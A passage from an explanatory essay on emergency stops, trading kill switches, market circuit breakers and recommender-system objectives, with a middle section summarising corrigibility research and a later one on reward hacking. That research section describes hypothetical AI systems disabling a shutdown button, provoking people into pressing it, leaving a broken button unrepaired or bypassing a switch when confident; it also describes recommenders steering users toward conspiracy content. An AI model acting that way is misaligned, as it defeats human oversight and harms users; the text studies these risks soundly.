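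The button also depends on someone noticing the danger and reaching it. If that takes two seconds, 6 metres of material pass over the roller before it begins to slow, whereas a fixed guard keeps hands away the whole time. ISO forbids designers to substitute an emergency stop for guards or other safeguards. The EU's Machinery Regulation likewise treats emergency stops as a backup. Where machines work together, the regulation requires stop controls that can also halt connected equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. It exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if a stop would not lessen the risk.

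### Stopping without a safe state

Pilots who disconnect an autopilot still have to fly the aircraft. Trading firms face a similar but less visible problem when they use a kill switch, which halts one firm's or one system's automated activity. The switch typically cancels orders that have not yet gone through, but completed trades stand, and the firm still has to manage any resulting positions.

A kill switch can expose a firm to losses if it stops a program between two linked trades. Suppose a program has just bought $10 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to offset losses on the shares if the market falls. If someone presses the kill switch before the second trade, the shares are unprotected, and a 3% fall in their price costs the firm $300,000. In 2026 the Bank of England took an interest in market-wide kill switches, which could leave many firms in this position at once.

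A trading version of a category 1 stop would let the program sell its holdings before it shut down. This works only if the selling code is correct. At Automated Trading Desk, a controlled stop that relied on the code with the swapped plus and minus signs would have increased the losses.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of its order router, SMARS. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what happened. SMARS received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to exchanges.

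The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was starting a new programme for retail investors' orders that day, and Knight had written code so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the new code to replace a function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The new code also reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had activated Power Peg.

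Knight began installing the new code on the eight servers on 27 July, a few at a time, and a technician missed one. No second technician checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. The flag now started the new function on seven servers, but on the eighth it started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending Knight staff emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

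Once trading began, the eighth server kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. Another part of Knight's system detected this completion but did not pass the information to SMARS. Technology staff searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

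In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, which means it sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later. Stopping the router left Knight with these positions, and it eventually lost more than $460 million on them, about 7% of their combined value. Other traders were also affected. In the shares of 37 companies, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

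Knight lacked an automatic stop on the output of its order router, SMARS. It checked orders before they reached the router but did not compare the orders going in with those coming out, and it had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. The unwanted shares built up in an internal account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over those 45 minutes, so an automatic link to the limit could have stopped the router almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

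People could also have stopped the router. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged in its reports during heavy trading. The technology staff were better placed to disconnect SMARS, but the SEC found that they had no clear guidance on when to take a malfunctioning system off the market. Disconnecting it would also have interrupted service to customers. Unlike a factory worker at an emergency stop, Knight's technicians had to weigh that interruption while trying to diagnose a fault they did not yet understand.

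Knight had a smaller failure ten months earlier, in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system but did not broadly review whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Rule 15c3-5 already required pre-trade limits, and the SEC (2013) announced Knight's settlement as its first enforcement action under the rule.

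### Pausing the market

A circuit breaker pauses trading across a market or in one security after a large price move. Nobody has to identify the faulty program first, and the pause gives traders time to check the news, correct mistakes and find buyers. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987. In the current version, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally pauses trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall normally pauses it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

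After the Flash Crash of 2010, regulators added price limits for individual securities. Gerig and Murphy (2016) explain how these work in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. For a large company's shares, the usual limits are 5% above and below a reference price, which follows the average price of trades over the last five minutes. If the reference price is $100, no trade may take place below $95. If the lowest asking price stays at $95 for more than 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for at least five minutes. The limits are twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the trading day, when prices normally move more.

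Both mechanisms worked badly on 24 August 2015. By 9:35 a.m. the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund had fallen 7.8% below its previous close, but the market-wide breaker did not trigger because the official index had fallen only 5.2%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* summarizes an SEC research note that explains the difference. The index generally uses prices from each share's main exchange, and until a share opened there that morning, the index used its closing price from the previous Friday. By 9:35 the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, so the breaker depended partly on out-of-date prices.

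A halt might not have helped. The fund was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute pause might have delayed the recovery.

The limits on individual securities had the opposite fault and triggered 1,278 times. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of these halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold many shares and trade like a single share. Traders estimate such a fund's value from the prices of the shares it holds, which is difficult when many of those shares have not started trading. Gerig and Murphy also found unusually heavy trading and a shortage of standing orders to absorb it. The quarter of funds that followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least closely.

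The 327 products averaged more than three halts each, and the rules for restarting trading probably contributed. NYSE Arca, the exchange that listed many of them, reopened a paused fund with an auction. For funds priced above $50, the auction price had to be within 1% of the last trade. Suppose a fund's holdings were worth $100 a share, but panicked selling had pushed its price down to $80. The auction price could be no higher than $80.80. If buyers then pushed the price up 10%, to about $89, it would reach the upper limit and trading could pause again.

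The exchange later called its 1% restriction too narrow and proposed widening it to 3%, according to the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015). Exchanges found that most halts affected securities with no trade in their opening auction. For those securities, the first reference price was the midpoint between buyers' and sellers' quotes, which was often misleading, so the exchanges changed the method in July 2016, according to a document published by the SEC. A further amendment, described in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017), made each pause last until the security's main exchange reopened trading in it.

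The fund industry's trade body, ICI, blamed the trading rules rather than the design of the funds. It had an interest in that conclusion, but the heads of two exchange groups agreed. The fault can also be described in terms of the Machinery Regulation's rule on connected equipment, since the exchanges had stopped or delayed some parts of a connected system while others kept running.

### China's circuit breaker and the magnet effect

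China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. Trading would pause for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 share index moved 5% from its previous close, and end for the day if it moved 7%. Jian, Zhu and colleagues give the timings in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index hit the 5% trigger at 1:12 p.m. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index had reached 7%. On 7 January the two halts came at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about a minute between them.

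Regulators suspended the breaker from the next day. Their spokesman, Deng Ge, said that the breaker was not the main reason for the fall but that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one (quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). Analysts told Fortune that the trigger levels were too low and too close together.

The usual explanation is the magnet effect, in which an approaching halt speeds up the selling that triggers it. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994. Traders who would otherwise spread their sales over time sell early because they fear being unable to sell later.

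Consider an investor who needs cash by the evening. Suppose that waiting would gain 1% if the market stayed open, but being unable to sell until tomorrow would cost 5%. If *p* is the probability of a halt, selling now is better when:

*p* × 5% > (1 − *p*) × 1%

This is true once *p* exceeds one in six. As the index falls towards the trigger, *p* rises and more investors decide to sell, which pushes the index closer to the trigger. Much depends on the length of the halt: if a 15-minute pause would cost this investor only 0.5%, selling early makes sense only when *p* exceeds two in three. In China, once the first pause ended, a further fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the US, the first two triggers are six points apart, and neither closes the market for the day.

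Jian and colleagues tested the theory with second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. As the index approached a circuit breaker's trigger level, sudden price jumps became significantly more likely, while the probability of a price fall and ordinary volatility changed little. More traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of standing orders did not change significantly. In a comparison period without the circuit breaker, distance to the same levels had no significant effect on jumps.

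This supports a limited form of the magnet effect, but the breaker was in force for only four trading days. Jian and colleagues say no major economic news came out during those days, which is debatable because weak manufacturing figures appeared on 4 January and China's central bank lowered the yuan's reference rate on 7 January. Either could have caused some of the selling.

The evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears a halt, and the paper's data support the model's predictions. But research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the four US market-wide halts of March 2020. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose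 just after those halts but that they helped stabilize the market overall. These findings need not conflict, because all four US halts lasted 15 minutes, which gave investors less reason to rush. Another possible remedy is to trigger halts based on volatility rather than price, which weakens the magnet effect in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*.

### Machines with a reason to avoid being stopped

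Traders who expect a halt may act differently before it comes. A factory roller cannot anticipate its emergency stop, so the designers need not consider how the roller will respond to the button. Alignment researchers study machines that can predict a shutdown and act on that prediction. An objective that such a machine can achieve better while running is enough for it to avoid being switched off, even if it has no survival instinct.

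Nate Soares and colleagues analysed the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). A corrigible system would let people correct it or shut it down. It would also avoid deceiving its programmers, repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve people's control over any machines it built.

Suppose a machine scores 100 points for finishing its task and 10 for shutting down when someone presses a button. It estimates a 50% chance that someone will press the button, so its expected score is 55. If it could disable the button by giving up 1 point, it would score 99, so a machine that maximizes its score would do so. If its designers raised the reward for shutting down to 150 points, the machine would do best by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly.

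The designers could instead make the two outcomes worth 100 points each. The machine would then gain nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown. But if the button broke and repairing it lost the machine 1 point, the machine would leave it broken. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong address a narrower problem, how to prevent a machine from learning the wrong lesson from being stopped. In their example, a robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or do the more valuable job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person switches the robot off and brings it indoors. If the robot earns 10 points for an uninterrupted trip outside, nothing for an interrupted one and 6 for sorting, going outside earns 5 points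 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although its owners never meant the interruptions as a penalty.

Whether this happens depends on how the robot learns. Many learning algorithms estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward *r* plus the value of what can follow, discounted by a factor *γ*. Two common ones calculate it differently:

Q-learning: *r* + *γ* · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

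Sarsa: *r* + *γ* · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Q-learning and Sarsa both learn using *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), the estimated value of taking action *a*′ in the next situation, *s*′. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if a person forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses the action the robot actually takes, including a forced one, so interruptions distort its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under stated conditions, including enough uninterrupted experience, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

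A third approach gives the machine a positive reason to leave the switch alone. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that is uncertain whether its plan is good for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off or wait and let the person decide. If *U* is the plan's value to the person and being off is worth zero, a person who always decides correctly makes waiting at least as good as the alternatives:

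E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose a robot's plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. Waiting for a person to allow or stop the plan is worth 6 if the person always decides correctly. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait as long as *e* is below 40%. But if the robot is 95% confident that its plan is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should defer only to a person who is wrong less than 5% of the time. A robot that is confident and mistaken would have a reason to bypass the switch when people most need it.

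Industrial standards have only begun to deal with machines that change their own behaviour. For control systems with "self-evolving behaviour", the EU's Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. This may be hard to achieve because, according to the alignment papers, a machine that understands its surroundings well enough might act to prevent the correction.

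The theory is less useful for deciding what state to leave the machine in, which is the problem that occupies stop-button designers. *Corrigibility* assumes that designers can specify a proper shutdown, and the off-switch game sets the value of being off at zero. For an aircraft in flight, being off might be worth −20 on the same scale. A person who saw that the robot's plan was worth −10 would then be right to let it continue, and the switch would not make the robot safer, even if it cooperated perfectly. Designers would first have to provide a better alternative, such as a simple backup controller that could land the aircraft.

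## Choosing what a recommender maximizes

Limits and stop switches offer little protection against a recommender that shows each person slightly worse videos every day. No single choice is bad enough to trigger a limit, and an employee watching the system would see nothing to stop. Companies that run recommenders have therefore worked mostly on getting the purpose right, the other remedy that follows from Wiener's argument. They choose a formula, measure how people respond and revise the formula by trial and error.

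### From a catalogue to a ranked list

Running the best model on every item would take too long, so recommenders first narrow the catalogue, a stage called candidate retrieval, and then rank what remains. For Reels, Facebook's short videos, a lightweight model selects roughly 10 to 100 clips for each person, according to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*. For posts from a person's connections, the candidates come from recent activity by friends, followed Pages and groups, according to Meta's *Ranking and content*.

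Larger models then estimate the probability that this person will like each candidate, comment on it, share it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*like · *p*like + *w*comment · *p*comment + …

People at the company choose the weights. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, while a post about a political quarrel has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment. If a like is worth 1 point and a comment 5, the photo scores 0.25 and the quarrel 0.19. If a comment is worth 30, the photo scores 0.5 and the quarrel 0.94. The quarrel ranks higher whenever a comment is worth more than eight likes.

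The last stage, re-ranking, adjusts the list as a whole. It might spread out several clips from one account, or push down items another model has flagged as spam.

Saying that a platform "maximizes engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, distinguish four levels of objective. The lowest is the set of weights in the ranking formula. The second is the metrics used to decide whether to launch a change, usually after an experiment of one or two weeks. The third is teams' goals for 6 to 12 months, and the fourth is the company's overall goals, such as revenue or daily users. A change that helps at one level can do harm at another.

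### From clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube designed its suggestions to generate views, which rewarded videos for attracting clicks even if people stopped watching at once. YouTube gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example when it explained why it was switching to watch time. It changed its suggested videos in March 2012 and announced the same change for search in October. YouTube later reported that views had immediately fallen by 20%, but it expected viewers to get more value from what they watched.

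*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes a later version of the system, which uses one deep-learning model to find candidate videos and another to rank them. The ranking model estimates how long a person will watch a video if YouTube offers it, counting zero if the person doesn't click. It uses weighted logistic regression, an adaptation of a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.

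Ordinary logistic regression would estimate the odds of a click, meaning the probability of a click divided by the probability of no click:

ln(odds) = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* describes the viewer and the video, and training sets *w* and *b*. Each impression, or showing of a video to a person, normally counts once in training. In YouTube's version, an impression without a click still counts once, but a click counts in proportion to the time the person watched. If *N* similar impressions produce *k* clicks with watch times *T*₁ to *T*ₖ, the model learns these odds:

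odds = Σ*T*ᵢ / (*N* − *k*)

The average watch time per impression, E[*T*], is Σ*T*ᵢ / *N*, and the click rate *P* is *k* / *N*. Therefore:

odds = E[*T*] / (1 − *P*)

When few people click, 1 − *P* is close to 1 and the odds are close to the expected watch time. For example, 1,000 impressions of a video might produce 50 views that last 240 seconds on average. The expected watch time is 12 seconds per impression, and the odds are 12,000 / 950, or 12.6. A video with a misleading title might get 100 views of 30 seconds each from the same number of impressions. It would rank higher by clicks, but its odds are lower, at 3,000 / 900, or 3.3.

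The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If people started half the videos they saw, the odds would be twice the expected watch time. This error would favour videos people are likely to start, a milder form of the bias YouTube was trying to remove.

Watch time is also an imperfect measure of value. The engineer who wrote YouTube's later account admitted that he sometimes stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language or improving his cooking.

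### Facebook's points for interaction

In 2017 Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that the News Feed would prioritize posts that spark conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". Facebook turned this into an internal points system called meaningful social interactions, or MSI. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, reports that staff built the first version in just over a month, using experiments and a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries.

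| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15, according to Metz |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment with at least five different words generally counted as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger therefore earned 9 points, compared with 0.3 for a stranger's like.

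*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses internal documents to describe the results. It lists the value of some event replies as 30 points. The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. But company researchers found that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage, which attracted comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new formula had moved its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own tone, although Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India.

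Facebook also came to judge proposed fixes by their effect on MSI. In spring 2020 it reduced the boost that civic and health posts got from predicted comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests had shown that this reduced the spread of false content. When staff proposed applying the change more widely, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but, according to a memo about the meeting, said "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

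Facebook took three years to stop counting angry reactions when it ranked posts. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the company counted each emoji reaction as five likes in 2017, four in 2018 and one and a half in 2020. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. In September 2020 Facebook cut the weight on anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. Users then saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity did not fall.

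Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticized the article's headline, and the formula had indeed given "love" the same five points as anger. Angry reactions were rare, at 429 million a week, compared with 11 billion "love" reactions and 63 billion likes. Even at five points each, they would have contributed less than 2% of the points from those three buttons, which may explain why removing those points reduced activity so little. Facebook adjusted other weights at about the same time, so the change to anger may not explain all of the improvement.

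Facebook had a separate safeguard that halved the scores of posts its models classified as harmful. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. Unlike a process plant's temperature limit, which stays at 95 degrees whatever the controller does, the penalty set no maximum on the score of a heavily boosted post.

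### The bug that raised Bing's revenue

During an experiment at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, a bug gave people very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked more useful than the bad results. Bing's executives tracked its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the company's own goals.

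Kohavi and colleagues resolved the puzzle by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose the average user normally has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries each, for a total of 20. A bug then raises queries per session to 2.3 but cuts sessions by 4%. The monthly total is now 9.6 × 2.3, or about 22 queries, a 10% rise even though people are starting to leave.

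The number of users cannot be an experiment's objective, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session should usually fall, since people want to finish quickly, but they also fall when people give up. Bing therefore had reason to reduce them only if people still completed their tasks. The main term to increase is sessions per user, on the reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues also assume that a better experience eventually attracts new users, an assumption this kind of experiment cannot test.

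Kohavi, Tang and Xu explain in *Introduction and Motivation* that Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, because maximizing revenue alone could lead a company to plaster its site with ads. Engineers often call a measure a guardrail metric if a change must not make it significantly worse, however much the change improves the main target. Guardrail metrics can detect only harm that appears before the experiment ends.

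### Measuring effects that take months

To measure slower effects, platforms withhold changes from some users for a long time. Facebook runs thousands of experiments a day, and Collis's *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes the company's holdout group, which receives none of the changes being tested. Comparing this group with everyone else gives the combined effect of many launches.

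In one holdout experiment, Facebook removed some of the quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the formula that ranked posts for a group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than other users after two years. If Facebook had looked only at the first month's figures, it would have had reason to remove the quality terms for everyone.

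Google used a more refined design to study ad blindness, people's learned habit of ignoring ads (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). If one group sees more ads than another for three months, a difference in clicks could come from the pages themselves or from what people have learned about ads. The researchers therefore showed both groups the same pages afterwards, so any remaining difference had to come from their earlier experience.

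This method gives no answer until the experiment is over. To follow the learning as it happened, the researchers added a third group. They chose new people for it each day and showed them the extra ads for that day only, while the long-term group had been seeing the extra ads for weeks. People's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads.

Suppose that extra ads increase clicks by 10% at first, but people gradually become 12% less likely to click. In the long run, clicks are 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968 times their original level, a loss of about 3%. Google found strong effects of this kind on phones and cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that this benefited both users and the business. Each study usually took about three months, so they had very few results for building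 a model to predict the effects of other changes.

### Surveys and quality labels

Companies can also ask people what they thought of an item. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Since most people never see the survey, a model predicts what they would have answered. Surveys of randomly chosen viewings have an advantage over likes and comments, which come disproportionately from a small number of very active people.

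The predictions are weak. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation. The wording of the survey question also matters. Posts qualify as "worth your time" so easily that the question barely separates good posts from very good ones. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey served partly to justify decisions the company already wanted to make.

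Quality labels come from trained evaluators rather than viewers. YouTube's evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the whole site. Viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube does not want to recommend them. After it began demoting such "borderline" videos in 2019, US viewers spent 70% less time watching recommended borderline videos from channels they did not subscribe to. This drop measures how well the demotion worked, not whether the evaluators were right.

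### What platform researchers agreed on

Cunningham and colleagues based their findings on a one-day workshop with 18 specialists, including staff from seven large platforms, and on published studies and leaked documents. Participants agreed that ranking posts by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer than showing them chronologically. In 2020 experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram when users got a mostly chronological feed for three months. However, the normal feeds in such comparisons also use quality scores and many other adjustments, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to ranking by engagement.

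The same complication affects the evidence on quality. Participants had often found that posts with high predicted engagement were lower in quality, especially in politics and health. Yet Facebook's chronological feed contained 70% more material from untrustworthy sources. These findings are compatible because switching to a chronological feed also removed the quality adjustments. Studying only the posts that people saw can also mislead. A post that scores low on either engagement or quality generally needs to score high on the other to reach the feed, so the ranking affects the relationship between the two.

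Participants generally believed that adding quality scores to the formula increases retention (people continuing to return). They also found that engagement which takes effort, such as writing a long comment or saving a post, is a better sign of retention than a quick tap. Engagement from people who usually disagree with each other tends to indicate higher quality. Settings that let people control how content is ranked for them are informative, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use them.

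Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

### The Retentive Relevance experiment

Some public evidence has since come from Meta. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people right after a video how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked other people whether the video was worth their time or matched their interests. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped, and the researchers reweighted the answers to account for differences between people who responded and those who did not.

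They first tested whether a person's answer helped predict if they would return to watch videos the next day. The baseline model already had 28 days of the person's behaviour and their activity on the same day. The table includes the AUC, which is the probability that a model scores a random person who returned above a random person who did not, and would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Information in the model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | AUC, users with little history |
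|---|---|---|---|
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| Likely to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Matches interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. This is less surprising given that the question asks people to predict the behaviour the researchers then measured.

For live ranking, the researchers built a model to estimate how each person would answer about each video. A video received a fixed bonus if the estimated probability of a positive answer was above 0.76. It received a penalty if the probability was below 0.38, and the penalty grew as the probability fell. Videos in between kept their original scores.

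In a 14-day experiment, sessions per user, a measure of retention, rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. That is about 3 extra sessions in every 10,000, and the true figure could be close to zero. The paper uses both percent and percentage points for this result, but percentage points would make little sense for a count of sessions. Reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%, which are much clearer improvements than the one in retention.

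The gap between a 5-point gain in accuracy and a 0.03% gain in sessions probably has several causes. The first test used people's real answers, whereas the ranking system had to predict them from data about videos and behaviour, much of which it already used. Bakhshi and colleagues also acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week experiment do not show that users benefit in the longer run.

### How platforms rank in 2026

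Facebook now uses a different survey for Reels. PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) gives the question as "How well does this video match your interests?" Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model of the answers increased engagement, retention and satisfaction. However, Bakhshi and colleagues found that a very similar question did not significantly improve predictions. Both results could be right, since a survey may help a system choose better videos even if one person's answer does little to predict whether they return the next day.

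YouTube's help page lists two aims: helping viewers find videos they want to watch and maximizing their long-term satisfaction. YouTube no longer describes watch time as its goal. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* (2026) covers a September interview in which Todd Beaupré, a senior director at YouTube, said the system combines clicks, watch time, surveys, likes and other signals, with weights that vary by person, device and moment. Watch time may count for more on a television, and a like for more on a phone. Beaupré was speaking to a YouTube employee on a YouTube channel and gave no data that outsiders could use to check his account.

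X published the source code of its recommender in January 2026 but removed the weights. Readers can learn from the code how X combines its signals, but they would need the weights to know which post comes first, as the example of the photo and the quarrel shows.

### Reward hacking with people in the loop

A recommender that maximizes clicks by promoting clickbait is a clear case of reward hacking. The Bing bug is close to reward hacking because it exposed a loophole that an optimizer could have found, although no system had searched for it.

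In Facebook's case, people did much of the exploiting. The ranking model predicted reactions and sorted posts, while publishers and political parties worked out which posts it ranked highly and produced more of them. Until 2020, for example, some people posted comments containing only a full stop, because each comment counted 15 times as much as a like. Fixing the model alone would not have stopped people from looking for the next weakness.

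Another difference, though one of degree, is that people reset the objective after seeing the results. YouTube and Facebook have changed their formulas many times in response to experiments, whereas an AI system in training typically pursues the same reward until its developers intervene, though they also revise rewards between training runs. Resetting the objective is a real but slow safeguard, and it depends on what the people in charge are trying to achieve. A company that launches whatever raises a metric is itself optimizing that metric through its experiments. If Bing had approved changes according to queries per user, its staff could have made search steadily worse through decisions that each looked sensible, even with every model working correctly.

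### Whether people who return are better off

Practitioners have moved from clicks to watch time and then towards retention because each was harder than the last to increase by disappointing people. The evidence partly supports them. In Facebook's two-year holdout and Google's ad studies, clickbait or more ads improved short-term metrics, but long-term metrics were better with what users probably preferred.

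But retention is still a proxy for satisfaction. It works best for a search engine, because dissatisfied people can easily switch to a competitor. People may return to a social network because their friends are there, or out of a habit they would like to break. Someone who regrets watching videos until two in the morning could truthfully answer "very likely" when Meta asks about coming back, and that answer would count as a success for the ranking system. Meta has less reason to worry about whether people return out of satisfaction or habit, since it earns money from the visit either way.

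Retention also misses effects on people who do not use the service. If a health rumour persuades someone to refuse a vaccine and a neighbour falls ill, retention figures do not capture the neighbour's illness. YouTube acknowledged that satisfied, returning viewers are not enough when it demoted flat-earth videos.

Researchers could check retention against broader measures of people's lives, but those measures barely change in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move well-being or political polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 formula and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the formula and a group that had gone without it for six months. The formula could still have been harmful, because publishers and political parties had changed what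 they posted, which affected both groups.

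## How recommenders change the people they learn from

Facebook's 2018 formula changed what publishers and political parties posted. Recommenders can also change what their users like. Someone who watches chess videos because a service keeps offering them may come to like chess. Engineers then train the next model on that person's viewing records, which look like evidence that the person liked chess all along.

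*Engineering a Safer Recommender System* examines this loop using system safety, which treats accidents as failures to control a system as a whole. It links widely reported recommender failures to flaws in how recommenders handle people's reactions. Researchers disagree about how much the loop matters in practice. AI safety researchers have built simulations in which a recommender learns to change its users, but experiments on live feeds have mostly found small effects or none.

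### Predicting the next click or planning ahead

Engineers have traditionally designed recommenders to satisfy people's current tastes. A growing number use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from experience to maximize a total of rewards over time:

total = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Each *r* is the reward from one recommendation, such as a click. If the discount factor *γ* is 0, only the next click counts. As *γ* approaches 1, later clicks count almost as much as the next one.

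Suppose a person clicks on 30% of the varied videos a service recommends. If the service recommended ten videos in a row about one conspiracy theory, the person would click on only 10% of them, but would then click on 50% of later videos about it. A system that always picks the video most likely to get the next click would never start showing the conspiracy videos, because 10% is less than 30%. Over 30 recommendations, however, the varied videos would get 9 clicks, while the conspiracy videos would get 11, with 1 from the first ten and 10 from the next twenty. A system that plans ahead to maximize total clicks would therefore choose the conspiracy videos if its plan covered more than 20 recommendations.

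The program can find this strategy without any concept of persuasion, as long as it has records showing that people clicked more after such a run. The same method can also find harmless strategies, such as introducing people to a hobby they go on to enjoy, and the click counts would not distinguish the two.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

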